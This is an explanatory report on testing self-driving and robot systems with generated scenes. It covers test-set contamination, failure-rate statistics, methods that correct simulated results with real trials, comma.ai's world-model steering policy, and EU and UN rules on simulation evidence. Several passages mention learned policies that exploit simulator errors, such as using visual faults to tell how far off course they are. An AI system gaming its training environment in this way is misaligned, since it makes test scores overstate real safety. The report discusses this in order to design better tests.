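The right split depends on the claim the test should support. A developer who plans to enter a new city needs test drives from places that are in neither the generator's training data nor the system's. Recordings made after the generator's training ended can't have been part of that training, and they contain new roadworks and new kinds of vehicle. If the software will run on a different car, the test should use that car, because its cameras are in different positions. For robots, new rooms and objects are the equivalent of new streets.

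### Why developers can't easily vouch for public datasets

It is very hard to show that a public driving recording was not in a world foundation model's training data, although it is sometimes possible to show that one was, as with the nuPlan recordings in Xiaomi's world model. These models learn from enormous collections of video, and their makers seldom publish a full list of the contents. Public driving datasets have been online for years, and clips from them appear in talks, tutorials and demonstration videos. A search for exact copies would miss clips that someone has cropped, compressed or covered with coloured boxes. A company that adapts another firm's base model may be unable to search that model's training data.

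Pretraining the generator on test data may do little harm, since one clip among many millions may barely affect the model. But nobody outside the company that trained the model can measure the effect. The simplest remedy is to collect new test data after freezing the generator and keep them private. A physical trial is particularly good for this, because no recording of it existed when the generator was trained. Developers have to check the dates again whenever they update the generator, since the new version may have learned from recordings made in the meantime.

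### How repeated use wears out a test set

A properly held-out test set still loses its value if developers use it repeatedly. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* notes that developers can overfit to a test set by modifying a model until it does well on that set, even if the model never trains on the test data.

Suppose a company releases a version of its software only after 300 real tests without a failure, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each version then has a 4.9% chance of passing ($0.99^{300}$). If the company tries 20 versions whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%, and a version that passes is no better than the rest. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the company would need to require about 600 tests without a failure for each version.

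That calculation assumes the engineers learn only whether a version passed. If they also see which scenes it failed, they can repair the behaviour in just those scenes, and the set gradually becomes training data. An independent team could keep the scenes secret and report only the overall result, but the engineers would lose information that helps them fix faults. A practical compromise is to use one real set for development, which engineers may study freely, and another for release decisions, which the test team regularly renews.

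### How many real tests a claim needs

Whatever road tests the law requires, the number of tests limits what a developer can claim. If a system fails each test independently with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

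*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the limits for typical robot studies as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. It takes about 300 to support the claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time. Each failure raises the requirement:

| Failures observed | Tests needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The developer has to fix the number of tests in advance. Continuing to test after each failure until the total looks good enough is another form of repeated use.

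Tests are also rarely fully independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. A common approximation divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of trials per session and $r$ is the correlation between trials within a session. With 30 sessions of ten trials and a correlation of 0.1, 300 trials count as about 158 independent ones. With no failures, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1.9%, rather than below 1%.

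The rule applies separately to each kind of situation. In the earlier example, 5% of pedestrians had an unusual outline. A random sample of 300 pedestrians would include about 15 of them, and detecting all 15 would only show that the detector misses fewer than 18% of such people. To get 300 unusual pedestrians by random sampling, engineers would need a sample of about 6,000. They could instead search for unusual pedestrians or stage the scenes, which is cheaper, as long as they report these results separately from those of the random sample.

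For fatal crashes, the numbers become impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of driving $d$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda d}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the required distance:

$$d = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

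A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. Waymo's driverless total, a little over 200 million miles, would be too short even if it included no deaths. Waymo has also changed its software many times, and strictly, the count starts again with each version that could behave differently.

Testing the rate of more frequent events takes much less driving. The United States has one crash of any kind per 535,000 miles, as noted earlier, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would show that a system crashes less often than that. Baidu drives roughly 700,000 kilometres with each new version. If no dangerous situation occurs in that distance, the rule of three supports a claim of fewer than one per 233,000 kilometres.

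Measuring a failure rate takes more data than putting a limit on it. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), which deals with the same problem in power grids, states that the relative error of a simple estimate from $n$ trials grows as $1/\sqrt{n\theta}$ when the event's probability $\theta$ falls. Since $n\theta$ is the expected number of failures, engineers need about 100 failures for a standard error of 10%. At the US fatality rate, that would take around nine billion miles.

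### Correcting many generated tests with a few real ones

Few developers can do this much real testing, so several groups have worked out how to combine a few real tests with many generated ones. The method comes from a statistical technique called control variates, and a newer form is called prediction-powered inference.

Engineers take a random sample of $n$ real cases and run the system on each case and on a generated copy of it. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the system fails real case $i$ and 0 if it passes, and let $G_i$ be the result for the copy. The engineers also run $N$ further generated tests with results $G'_j$. The estimated real failure rate is:

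$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - G_i)$$

The first term is the failure rate in the generated tests. The second is the average difference between real and generated results on the matched pairs, and it corrects the first.

Suppose a system fails 2% of a very large number of generated tests, and engineers also run 400 matched pairs:

| | Fails the generated copy | Passes the generated copy | Total |
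|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the real case | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Passes the real case | 2 | 378 | 380 |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 400 |

The estimate is:

$$0.02 + \frac{20 - 8}{400} = 0.05$$

The real tests alone also give 5%, because 20 of 400 failed. The generated tests add precision by showing whether the sample contains unusually easy or hard cases. The system failed eight of the 400 copies (2%), the same rate as in the large generated set, so the sample looks typical. If it had failed 12 copies, the sample would have looked harder than usual, and the estimate would have dropped to 4%.

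The gain in precision is small in this example. The standard error of the real tests alone is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 400}$, or 1.09 percentage points. With the correction, it depends on how much the differences $Y_i - G_i$ vary, and it comes to 0.99 points. Multiplying all the generated results by the best weight, about 0.71, reduces it to 0.97. With that weight and a very large number of generated tests, the variance of the estimate is:

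$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between real and generated results across the pairs, and it equals 0.46 in the example. The variance therefore falls by 21%, and the 400 pairs are about as informative as 507 real tests alone. Running more generated tests can't improve on this, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs.

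A shared blind spot means generated tests no longer reduce the number of real tests needed, but it does not bias the estimate. Suppose all 20 real failures involve child trailers, which the generator leaves out of its copies. The system passes those 20 copies and fails eight generated tests in other scenes. The estimate is still 5%, because the second term includes the real failures. But the correlation is now close to zero, so the generated tests add almost nothing, and without the weight they increase the standard error to 1.31 points. A policy that has learned to exploit the world model causes a similar problem. It succeeds in almost every generated test, and results that vary so little cannot help predict which real tests will fail.

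The estimate is valid only if the real cases are a random sample of the conditions in which the system will be used. If engineers take all 400 cases from sunny motorways, the correction applies only to sunny motorways. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a good procedure for robot tests, first drawing all the cases and then randomly choosing which ones to run physically.

The pairs must also be held out. Suppose the generator trained on recordings of the 400 real tests and reproduces every outcome, including the 20 failures, but the tested system fails in 2% of the generator's other scenes. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is 2% with a standard error close to zero, although the true rate is about 5%. Engineers have to use each real case to make its copy, but they should freeze the generator, the tested system and the copying procedure before they do.

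### Savings in practice

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured how much real testing such corrections save. Badithela and colleagues call their method SureSim. The first two rows below come from Sim2Val and the other three from SureSim:

| System and measurement | Matched pairs | Correlation | Saving |
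|---|---|---|---|
| Car at junctions, distance to the nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 82.9% less variance |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |
| Robot arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

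In the driving experiment, 138 pairs and 781 further simulated scenes gave the same precision as 807 real samples. This is probably close to the best case. The simulator reconstructed drives that the same policy had already completed, so the simulated car was unlikely to leave the recorded path, and its distance to other vehicles would have been nearly the same as in the real drive. The experiment also measured an average distance, which varies in every scene, rather than a rare failure.

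For the four-legged robot, the simulator's results barely predicted which speed commands the real robot would follow poorly. Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6%, because those 50 pairs were no longer available for the estimate. They equate this reduction with 38% more real tests. Since the variance of a simple average is inversely proportional to the number of tests, a 6% reduction is equivalent to only about 6% more tests. The 38% figure seems to leave out the 50 pairs used to train the network.

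SureSim tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Badithela and colleagues made a digital copy of each physical object from a single photograph. The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. With 60 pairs of physical objects and digital copies, plus 700 extra simulated objects, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16.

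By the variance formula, a correlation of 0.72 would save nearly half the real trials. SureSim saved less, partly because it uses no weight and partly because its intervals remain valid for small samples. Badithela and colleagues warn that Sim2Val's intervals lack this guarantee because they rely on a variance estimated from the same few pairs. The risk is greater when failures are rare. In the 400-pair example, the correlation of 0.46 depends on just six joint failures.

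The last two rows show how fragile the correlation can be. The general policy did worse from one of the four starting positions than from the others, both on the physical arm and in the simulator. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the correlation disappeared. The simulator reflected the difference between an easy and a hard position, but it could not predict which objects the robot would drop. Developers who measure the correlation on a mix of easy and hard tests may therefore expect savings that they will not get on tests of similar difficulty.

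All of these studies used reconstructions or physics simulators. Badithela and colleagues mention video world models only as a possible next step, so the saving from pairing real trials with a world model is still unknown. The same formula applies, but the correlation would probably be lower for a policy trained in that world model than for one trained elsewhere.

Matched copies are sometimes impossible, for example when nobody knows the exact positions of the objects in front of a robot. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copy with a network that predicts the test result from an image of the scene. The network can be trained on data from simulations, older versions of the policy or other countries. Engineers then correct its predictions with real results held out of its training. For a policy trained in the United States and evaluated on German roads, this reduced the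 variance by 15% to 20%. The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from an experiment in which a closed-loop simulation stood in for the real world.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses a simulator to help estimate a system's real failure rate. For every possible rate, the algorithm starts with an imaginary sum of money and bets against that rate before each real test, using simulated results to decide how much to stake. If the rate is the true one, the bets don't make money on average. Once the sum has grown twentyfold, the algorithm rules the rate out, and the rates that remain form a 95% confidence interval. A bad simulator makes the interval wider, but the 95% guarantee still holds. Engineers may also check the result after each test and stop when they like, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. In Chen and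 Weng's experiments, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real samples.

Physical trials can also be reduced without a simulator, so the saving does not depend on how well one matches reality. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that scoring a robot's progress instead of plain success or failure, and stopping once the result is clear, cuts physical trials by about 45%. In one comparison, 18 trials with graded scores established a difference that would have taken 80 trials scored as success or failure. This method saved more trials than SureSim did.

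None of these methods is good at finding rare failures, because they estimate averages. If a system fails in one case in a million, 400 random pairs will almost certainly contain no failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) makes this point about control variates and instead uses cheap tests to decide where to look for failures on the real system. Generated tests then flag possible failures, and real tests confirm or rule out each one. But a search guided by a generator will seldom lead to situations the generator can't produce, so developers also need real cases chosen without using it.

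### Generators fitted to the test data

When real test data are scarce, a developer can also train a generator on them and use it to produce more. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose this for small groups, such as older Black people in a US census dataset. Their method, 3S Testing, has three steps:

1. Train a generator on the real test set, which the tested model has never seen.
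2. Generate many examples of the group in question.
3. Measure the tested model's performance on them.

The tested model could not have learned this generator's errors, but the method adds no information about the world. It helps when the generator can apply patterns from the whole test set to a group with few examples.

Suppose a model is correct for 80% of a small group, and the test set contains 20 real members of that group. The standard error of the accuracy measured on them is about nine percentage points. If the generator introduces an error of five points and almost no random variation, the accuracy measured on generated data will usually be closer to the truth. With 400 real members, the standard error would be only two points, and the real data would give the better estimate.

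Van Breugel and colleagues, in experiments mostly on tabular data, estimated performance on small groups more accurately with generated data than with the real test data alone. They also trained several generators and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. This spread does not reflect errors that all the generators share, such as leaving out child trailers because the test set contains none.

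3S Testing can also simulate changed conditions, such as an older population. It changes how common certain features are and assumes that everything else still relates to them in the same way. A driving developer could use it to simulate twice as much night driving, provided the additional nights resemble the recorded ones. The assumption would fail in a city with different street lighting.

*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* provides a mathematical bound for this kind of test. It divides all possible cases into regions. Let $q_i$ be the share of generated cases that fall in region $i$, $a_i$ the system's average loss on real cases there, and $d_i$ the average difference in loss between a generated and a real case in that region. With a very large number of samples:

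$$\sum_i q_i a_i \le R_q(f) + \sum_i q_i d_i$$

As before, $R_q(f)$ is the average loss on generated data. The bound is useful because engineers can estimate $d_i$ from a few labelled real cases. But the left-hand side weights the real loss in each region by how often the generator produces that region, not by how often it occurs on the road. In the pedestrian example, the unusual outlines have a weight of zero, so the bound applies to a miss rate of 2% instead of the true 4.9%.

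The paper also gives a lower bound that uses the real frequencies. Its practical method searches for generated cases that make this bound as high as possible. This can show that a system is worse than its developer hoped, but not that it is good enough. Because the real frequencies are unknown, the method uses the generator's frequencies, on the assumption that a good generator closely matches reality. This assumption fails where the generator has a blind spot. Developers could instead estimate the frequencies from a random sample of real drives.

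Once a generator has been fitted to the test set, those recordings can't be used to check whether the generator is accurate. If the generator's output later enters the system's training data, the same recordings can't be used to test the system either.

### A driving policy tested outside its world model

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer can train a policy in a world model and test it elsewhere. In the study, comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software for ordinary cars, compared three ways of training a steering policy. One policy only imitated recorded human driving. Another practised in a simulator that uses estimated distances to shift recorded images to a new viewpoint. The third practised in a world model trained on up to 400,000 one-minute driving recordings.

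The world model receives about two seconds of a real drive and one second from later in the same drive, and generates the video in between. Since it has the human driver's later position, it can also compute how the policy should steer to get there. The model therefore supplies both the images and the correct steering, so testing the policy in the same model would have been circular in both respects.

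Goff and colleagues had seen policies exploit simulation errors. In the image-shifting simulator, the visual faults grew as the car moved away from the recorded path, and a policy could use them to tell how far off course it was. To make such tricks harder, they limited how much information the policy's image network could pass on. They then tested all three policies in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator, and on 1,500 recordings that they had held out:

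| Test | Imitation only | Image-shifting simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, settling into the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| MetaDrive, changing lanes | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error in the planned path on held-out recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The imitation policy did best on the real recordings but failed most of the MetaDrive tests. On a recording, its steering has no effect on the next image, so small errors cannot build up as they do on a road. Held-out real data can therefore rank policies wrongly if the test is not closed-loop. The results of the two policies trained in simulation are too close to tell apart with so few scenarios. Even passing 24 out of 24 would only show that the failure rate is below about 12%, and only if the scenarios were a random sample of normal driving.

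For the real closed-loop test, comma.ai put both policies into its users' cars, where they steered while a conventional system controlled the speed and the driver supervised. Over about two months, a group of 500 users made 40,026 trips with the policy from the world model and had it switched on for 52.5% of the distance, compared with 48.1% for the policy from the image-shifting simulator. This is good evidence that a policy trained in a world model can steer real cars well enough for people to keep using it. The difference between the policies is harder to interpret because it may reflect different roads or trips.

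The share of distance driven with the system on measures usefulness more than safety, because drivers can correct a dangerous movement and switch the system back on. The same trips could have supported a stronger claim if comma.ai had counted serious steering errors. If it had found none in 40,026 independent trips, the rate would have been below about one in 13,000 trips.

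## What regulations and standards ask of simulated tests

The European Union lets manufacturers of driverless vehicles use simulation as evidence of safety, but they must compare the simulator with physical tests and pass tests on tracks and public roads. The physical tests can expose an error shared by the generators of the training and test data if they include the situation in which it occurs. The EU requirements do not require the two generators to be independent. The United Nations rules that governments adopted in June 2026 also combine simulated and physical tests.

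### How the EU assesses a simulator

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer can put it on the market. It covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. The European Commission amended the annex on testing in March 2026, but the wording quoted below is from 2022.

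Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety case, particularly for scenarios that are hard to test on a track or in traffic. They must show that the simulator is valid for the scenario in question and provide evidence of the "correlation of the outcome with physical tests".

The regulation calls the review of this evidence a credibility assessment. The manufacturer compiles a "simulation handbook", which the authority examines. The main steps are these:

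1. Describe the simulation tools, the purpose of the tests, the assumptions and the known limitations.
2. Keep every version of the tools that produced data for certification, and record which version produced which data.
3. Document the data used to validate the simulator and the method of fitting its parameters to real data.
4. Check the code, estimate numerical errors and identify the parameters that affect the results most.
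5. Compare the simulator with the real world, using measures such as the detection rate, vehicle speeds or the moment when braking begins.
6. Estimate how uncertain the results are, and add safety margins where necessary.

Not every tool needs the full assessment. How thorough the assessment must be depends on how badly people could be hurt if the tool were wrong and how strongly its results influence the driving system.

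The regulation sets no minimum correlation between simulated and physical results. The manufacturer chooses the measures, defines the threshold and justifies the tolerance. This allows weak evidence, because simulated scores can correlate closely with physical results and still be too high. An authority would learn more from the difference between simulated and physical failure rates for each kind of scenario.

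The manufacturer can also choose whether to compare the complete simulator with reality or only parts of it, such as the camera model or the vehicle's braking. A camera model may reproduce recorded images well and a traffic model may reproduce recorded speeds, but this doesn't show that the two work together when the tested car does something no recorded driver did. The authority is allowed, but not required, to run physical tests of the complete simulator.

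Some of the steps suit a conventional simulator better than a generator. Engineers can vary the tyre friction in a physics model and see how the braking distance changes. A world model has billions of weights that don't individually represent quantities like friction, so its developers would have to vary the prompts, starting images and actions instead. The regulation also requires manufacturers to measure the variance of simulators that use random numbers and to make their runs repeatable, but neither step reveals an error that occurs with every random seed.

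### Track and road tests that remain compulsory

The regulation states that "simulation shall not be a substitute for physical tests" and that approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, except those outside the conditions for which the vehicle is designed.

| Place | Compulsory tests |
|---|---|
| Test track | Keeping in lane, changing lanes, avoiding people and obstacles, not braking hard for harmless objects, following another vehicle, and reacting when a vehicle cuts in or swerves to reveal an obstacle |
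| Public road | Junctions and roundabouts, traffic rules and roadworks, and parking |

Further tests cover driving inside car parks, motorways and the switch from manual to automated driving.

Among other requirements, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h and a cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h. Obstacles can include a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or a ball. The car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Tests for unnecessary braking are useful when a system has trained on generated data, because a detector that learned from labels for pedestrians the generator failed to draw may report people on an empty road.

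These tests are independent of the generator in two ways. The car uses its real sensors, and the authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature. The minimum list does not include a cyclist towing a child trailer, but the authority can request additional scenarios, and a test with such a cyclist could expose that blind spot.

A track test can appear to confirm a misleading result from a generated test if its designers omit the same cases as the generator. Testers may use soft dummies instead of people, and these usually have ordinary outlines. If all of them did, the detector in the earlier pedestrian example would do as well on the track as in the generated test, and neither result would show how often it misses people with unusual outlines.

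The regulation sets out which variations to test but not how many times to repeat them, apart from a minimum duration of five minutes for the lane-keeping test. A few successful runs can't establish a low failure rate.

### Would the EU rules catch a related test generator?

A manufacturer could train a driving system on scenes from a world model, test it in the same model and still satisfy the credibility assessment. Nothing in the assessment requires the test generator to have a different base model or different training data. Several provisions could nevertheless expose the link or its effects:

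| Provision | What it could expose | How a shared error could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with physical tests | An error in any situation that the comparison includes | The comparison omits the situation |
| Documentation of validation data | Recordings that cover too few kinds of situation | The generator has already learned from the recordings |
| Explanation of inputs from other organisations | A base model from an outside supplier | The manufacturer uses that base for both training and testing |
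| Estimate of uncertainty due to modelling assumptions | Differences between two generators | Both generators have the same gap |
| Compulsory physical tests | Failures with real sensors on tracks and roads | The failure is rare or the test list omits it |

The largest gap is in the rules on data. The manufacturer must document the "data used to validate the model" and show that they cover what the simulator is meant to do. But the assessment does not require validation data that were not used to build the simulator. A generator trained on the validation recordings may reproduce them accurately and simulate other streets much less accurately. The manufacturer must also document how it fitted the simulator's parameters, which for a generator could reasonably include training, but it does not have to compare the generator's training data with the driving system's.

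An authority might still discover that the driving software and the simulator are related, because the regulation elsewhere requires manufacturers to identify the "design methods and tools used" for that software. If a manufacturer names the same world model there and in the simulation handbook, an attentive assessor could ask what errors the software and simulator share. The answer would depend on how much detail the manufacturer gave, since the quoted phrase does not mention training data or pretrained models.

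The provision on outside inputs could help in a similar way. A manufacturer whose simulator relies on another organisation's products must explain why it trusts "the quality and integrity of those inputs". This would apply to a car company that adapts a technology firm's world foundation model. But the company could give a good explanation of the model's quality without mentioning that its driving system started from the same weights.

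The regulation comes closest to recommending a second generator in its rules on uncertainty, which suggest "comparing the output of different modelling approaches whenever possible" to estimate the effect of modelling assumptions. Two generators fine-tuned from the same base model could count as different approaches, and their agreement would lower the estimated uncertainty even where both were wrong. The suggestion is therefore most useful when the approaches also differ in their data.

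Regulators can reasonably decline to prescribe how the training and test generators may be related. They would have to decide how much difference is enough, and nobody has measured that for driving. A strict rule could also lead manufacturers to replace an accurate simulator with a less accurate one just because the second is unrelated to the training generator. Strong results on the road are better evidence than the use of an unrelated generator, so it is sensible for rules to focus on real outcomes. But regulators can see real outcomes only for situations that somebody tests physically, and they have to rely more on the simulator for the rest. Requiring manufacturers to disclose what the two generators share would burden them much less than a ban on related generators, and it would help authorities choose their physical tests.

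Under the regulation, the parameters of critical scenarios should not be limited to values already found in databases. This could prompt engineers to look for situations that the fleet never recorded. The requirement helps less if they then use a generator to produce such a situation and the generator depicts it inaccurately.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for fully automated driving: UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and a global technical regulation (GTR), under a 1998 agreement. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries that apply the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in all of them without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, Canada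 and China, has no such mutual recognition.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Korea Herald quotes the secretary of the responsible UN working party as expecting them to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would do so about a month after adoption. The secretary's date is probably more reliable for Regulation No. 185, because he named a specific month and works on the rules.

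Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. According to WAM, virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", and manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the same three kinds of test for the GTR, along with a safety case and monitoring after deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

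Under UN Regulation No. 185, a type-approval authority reviews this evidence, while under the GTR another designated assessor may do so, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The reviewers also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. That audit could catch a shared blind spot if the assessor thinks of a situation that the manufacturer and its generators left out.

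According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 proposal to amend the GTR would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. If the generator shares a base model or training data with the system being tested, that could be an important limitation. But a manufacturer might list only visible faults, such as poor rendering of heavy rain, unless the assessor asks about the generator's origins. The proposal also clarifies that certain detailed provisions apply when "confirmatory track testing is conducted or required".

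These summaries describe the criteria in general terms and don't settle whether a manufacturer may use one generator for both training and testing, or whether it has to disclose doing so. Assessors may get more direction from a guidance document that the working party was due to discuss in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the document's purposes as helping people interpret the requirements, advising on evidence and making assessments more consistent. The guidance would be a natural place to explain what counts as an independent simulated test.

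Governments and manufacturers are also discussing whether to allow virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in UN vehicle regulations more generally. The UK and the European Commission have made a proposal based on Regulation No. 185, and the international association of carmakers has presented its own approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, unresolved issues include levels of credibility, safety margins and the qualifications of the authorities. A well-validated physics model may be an adequate substitute for a physical braking test. But if a driving system learned from a generator related to the one that produces its virtual tests, replacing a physical test could remove the only check that does not share the generator's errors.

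### The United States, the United Kingdom and industry standards

The United States has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. In January 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for public comments on the draft GTR, including on whether the proposed tests are feasible, whether they would improve safety, and whether they conflict with existing US standards. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the draft's main subjects, which include the testing system and environment that a manufacturer used to show that its vehicle is safe.

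The notice imposes no requirements on simulation, and the UN vote did not make the GTR binding on American companies. NHTSA explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for incorporating all or part of a GTR into national law. A country that decides it can't do so gives the UN forum its reason in writing. American robotaxi operators would therefore have to prove the credibility of their simulators under the GTR only if a further US decision required it.

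In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves many details of authorisation to later regulations. Such a standard concerns how a vehicle performs on the road, so a high score in tests produced by a generator related to the one that trained it would not by itself show that the vehicle meets the standard.

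Two standards are also relevant: ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which concerns the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 (first published in 2020), which concerns safety cases for autonomous products. A standard on datasets can catch circular validation only if its definition of independent data covers where the examples came from, including the generator's base model and training recordings. If the standard only prohibits using the same example twice, a developer can comply by generating two batches of scenes with different random seeds, even though both batches may share the same errors.

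An assessor can also find the problem by challenging each step of the argument in a safety case. A manufacturer may argue that its system is safe around cyclists because it passed a million generated tests. The assessor can ask why those tests represent real cyclists, and whether the system learned about cyclists from the same generator. Disclosure is again important, because the assessor must know enough about the system's training to ask.

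### Evidence from vehicles in service

Monitoring after approval can reveal situations that the developer's tests omitted. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of safety-critical events, including collisions in which the automated system was active and someone needed medical attention. Manufacturers have one month to report certain other problems, such as the system operating outside its intended conditions. They must also submit a yearly report, with events counted per hour of operation or per kilometre.

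In the annual report, the manufacturer has to demonstrate that "no inconsistencies are detected" compared with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on the market. This is a direct check for inflated test results, because if generated tests supported a low predicted collision rate and the fleet's actual rate is much higher, the manufacturer has to explain the difference. It must also report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios, which could include a blind spot shared by the generative model and the system trained on its data.

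Such a comparison can take a long time to become conclusive. Suppose the tests before approval predict one critical event per million kilometres, but the true rate is two. After three million kilometres, the authority would expect three events, but six would occur on average. If it investigates only when there are at least seven, it has a 3% chance of a false alarm and a 39% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled. After 30 million kilometres, it could investigate only when there are at least 40 events and detect the doubling more than 99% of the time, with a false-alarm rate just under 5%. These figures assume that events are independent and that the software does not change.

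Monitoring also depends on noticing events. A collision is hard to overlook, but a car that fails to detect a child trailer and passes too close to it may record no sign of a problem. The EU rules require reports of safety-critical events "known to the manufacturer". To find near misses that the car did not recognise, engineers would have to review a random sample of the raw recordings or use a separate detector that does not miss the same things.

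In the United States, recalls provide some public evidence of faults in vehicles already on the road. Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads and closed construction zones. Waymo had shown a simulated flooded area when it announced the Waymo World Model in February that year. We know of no source that attributes either recall to generated tests, and the demonstration is not evidence of such a link. A developer can generate convincing floodwater without testing whether the car stops before entering it. Even if the developer had run that test, the fault could have come from the car's sensors, map or planning software rather than an error in the generated scene.

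The two situations also show how unevenly a fixed list of physical tests can cover real hazards. The EU's compulsory road tests include roadworks marked by signs and cones, as well as access restrictions, where these are relevant to the vehicle, but they do not specifically include floods. If a condition is not physically tested but may occur where the vehicle operates, the manufacturer must show in its safety documentation that the vehicle remains under safe control. The manufacturer may use simulation to show this, so a generator's errors matter most in the situations that the physical tests leave out.

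## What results from generated tests can support

Generated tests can support claims of very different strength. The table lists six claims from weakest to strongest, the evidence each one needs, and what a test can contribute when it comes from the same generator as the training data.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Contribution of a circular test |
|---|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | One failed run, repeated with the real system | Genuine failures, but few from shared blind spots |
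| A known bug has not returned | A test that the faulty version fails and the new version passes | Often enough, unless engineers fixed the bug with scenes from the same generator |
| Version B is better than version A | Real results showing that the test ranks similar versions correctly | A way to discard poor versions |
| The system handles a listed scenario | Passes across the scenario's variations, some of them repeated in reality | A search for variations that fail |
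| The failure rate is below a given number | Enough real tests, chosen at random from the conditions of use | Some extra precision, once real results correct it |
| No unknown hazard remains | No test can establish this | Nothing about situations the generator can't produce |

A generated test for a known bug is fairly safe to rely on because engineers already know that the old software should fail it. If a car once drove too close to a child trailer, they can generate a similar scene and confirm that the old software fails in it. This shows that the generator draws the trailer well enough to trigger the fault. But if they fix the fault by training on 500 trailers from the same generator, the new version may only have learned how that generator draws trailers. Testing it on a recording of a real trailer would show whether the fix works outside generated scenes.

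Comparing two versions of a system is unfair if one has trained on more of the test generator's output, because its score is likely to be inflated more. World models have ranked robot policies well in several studies, but this may not hold for policies trained inside them.

Real recordings allow at least a rough estimate of how often a system will meet unknown hazards. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the probability that the next case will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases seen. If 10,000 recorded encounters include 30 kinds that occurred only once, about 0.3% of future encounters will be of a kind not yet recorded, if conditions stay the same. For generated scenes, the same calculation only estimates how often the generator will produce a kind of scene that the engineers have not yet seen.

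### Why a failure is worth more than a pass

One example is enough to show that a system can fail. If the example is generated, the failure may come from an error in the generated data, so engineers need to check it, but a few real trials may be enough to confirm it. To show that the system won't fail, engineers have to test the situations where it might, and generated tests leave out those that the generator also left out of the training data.

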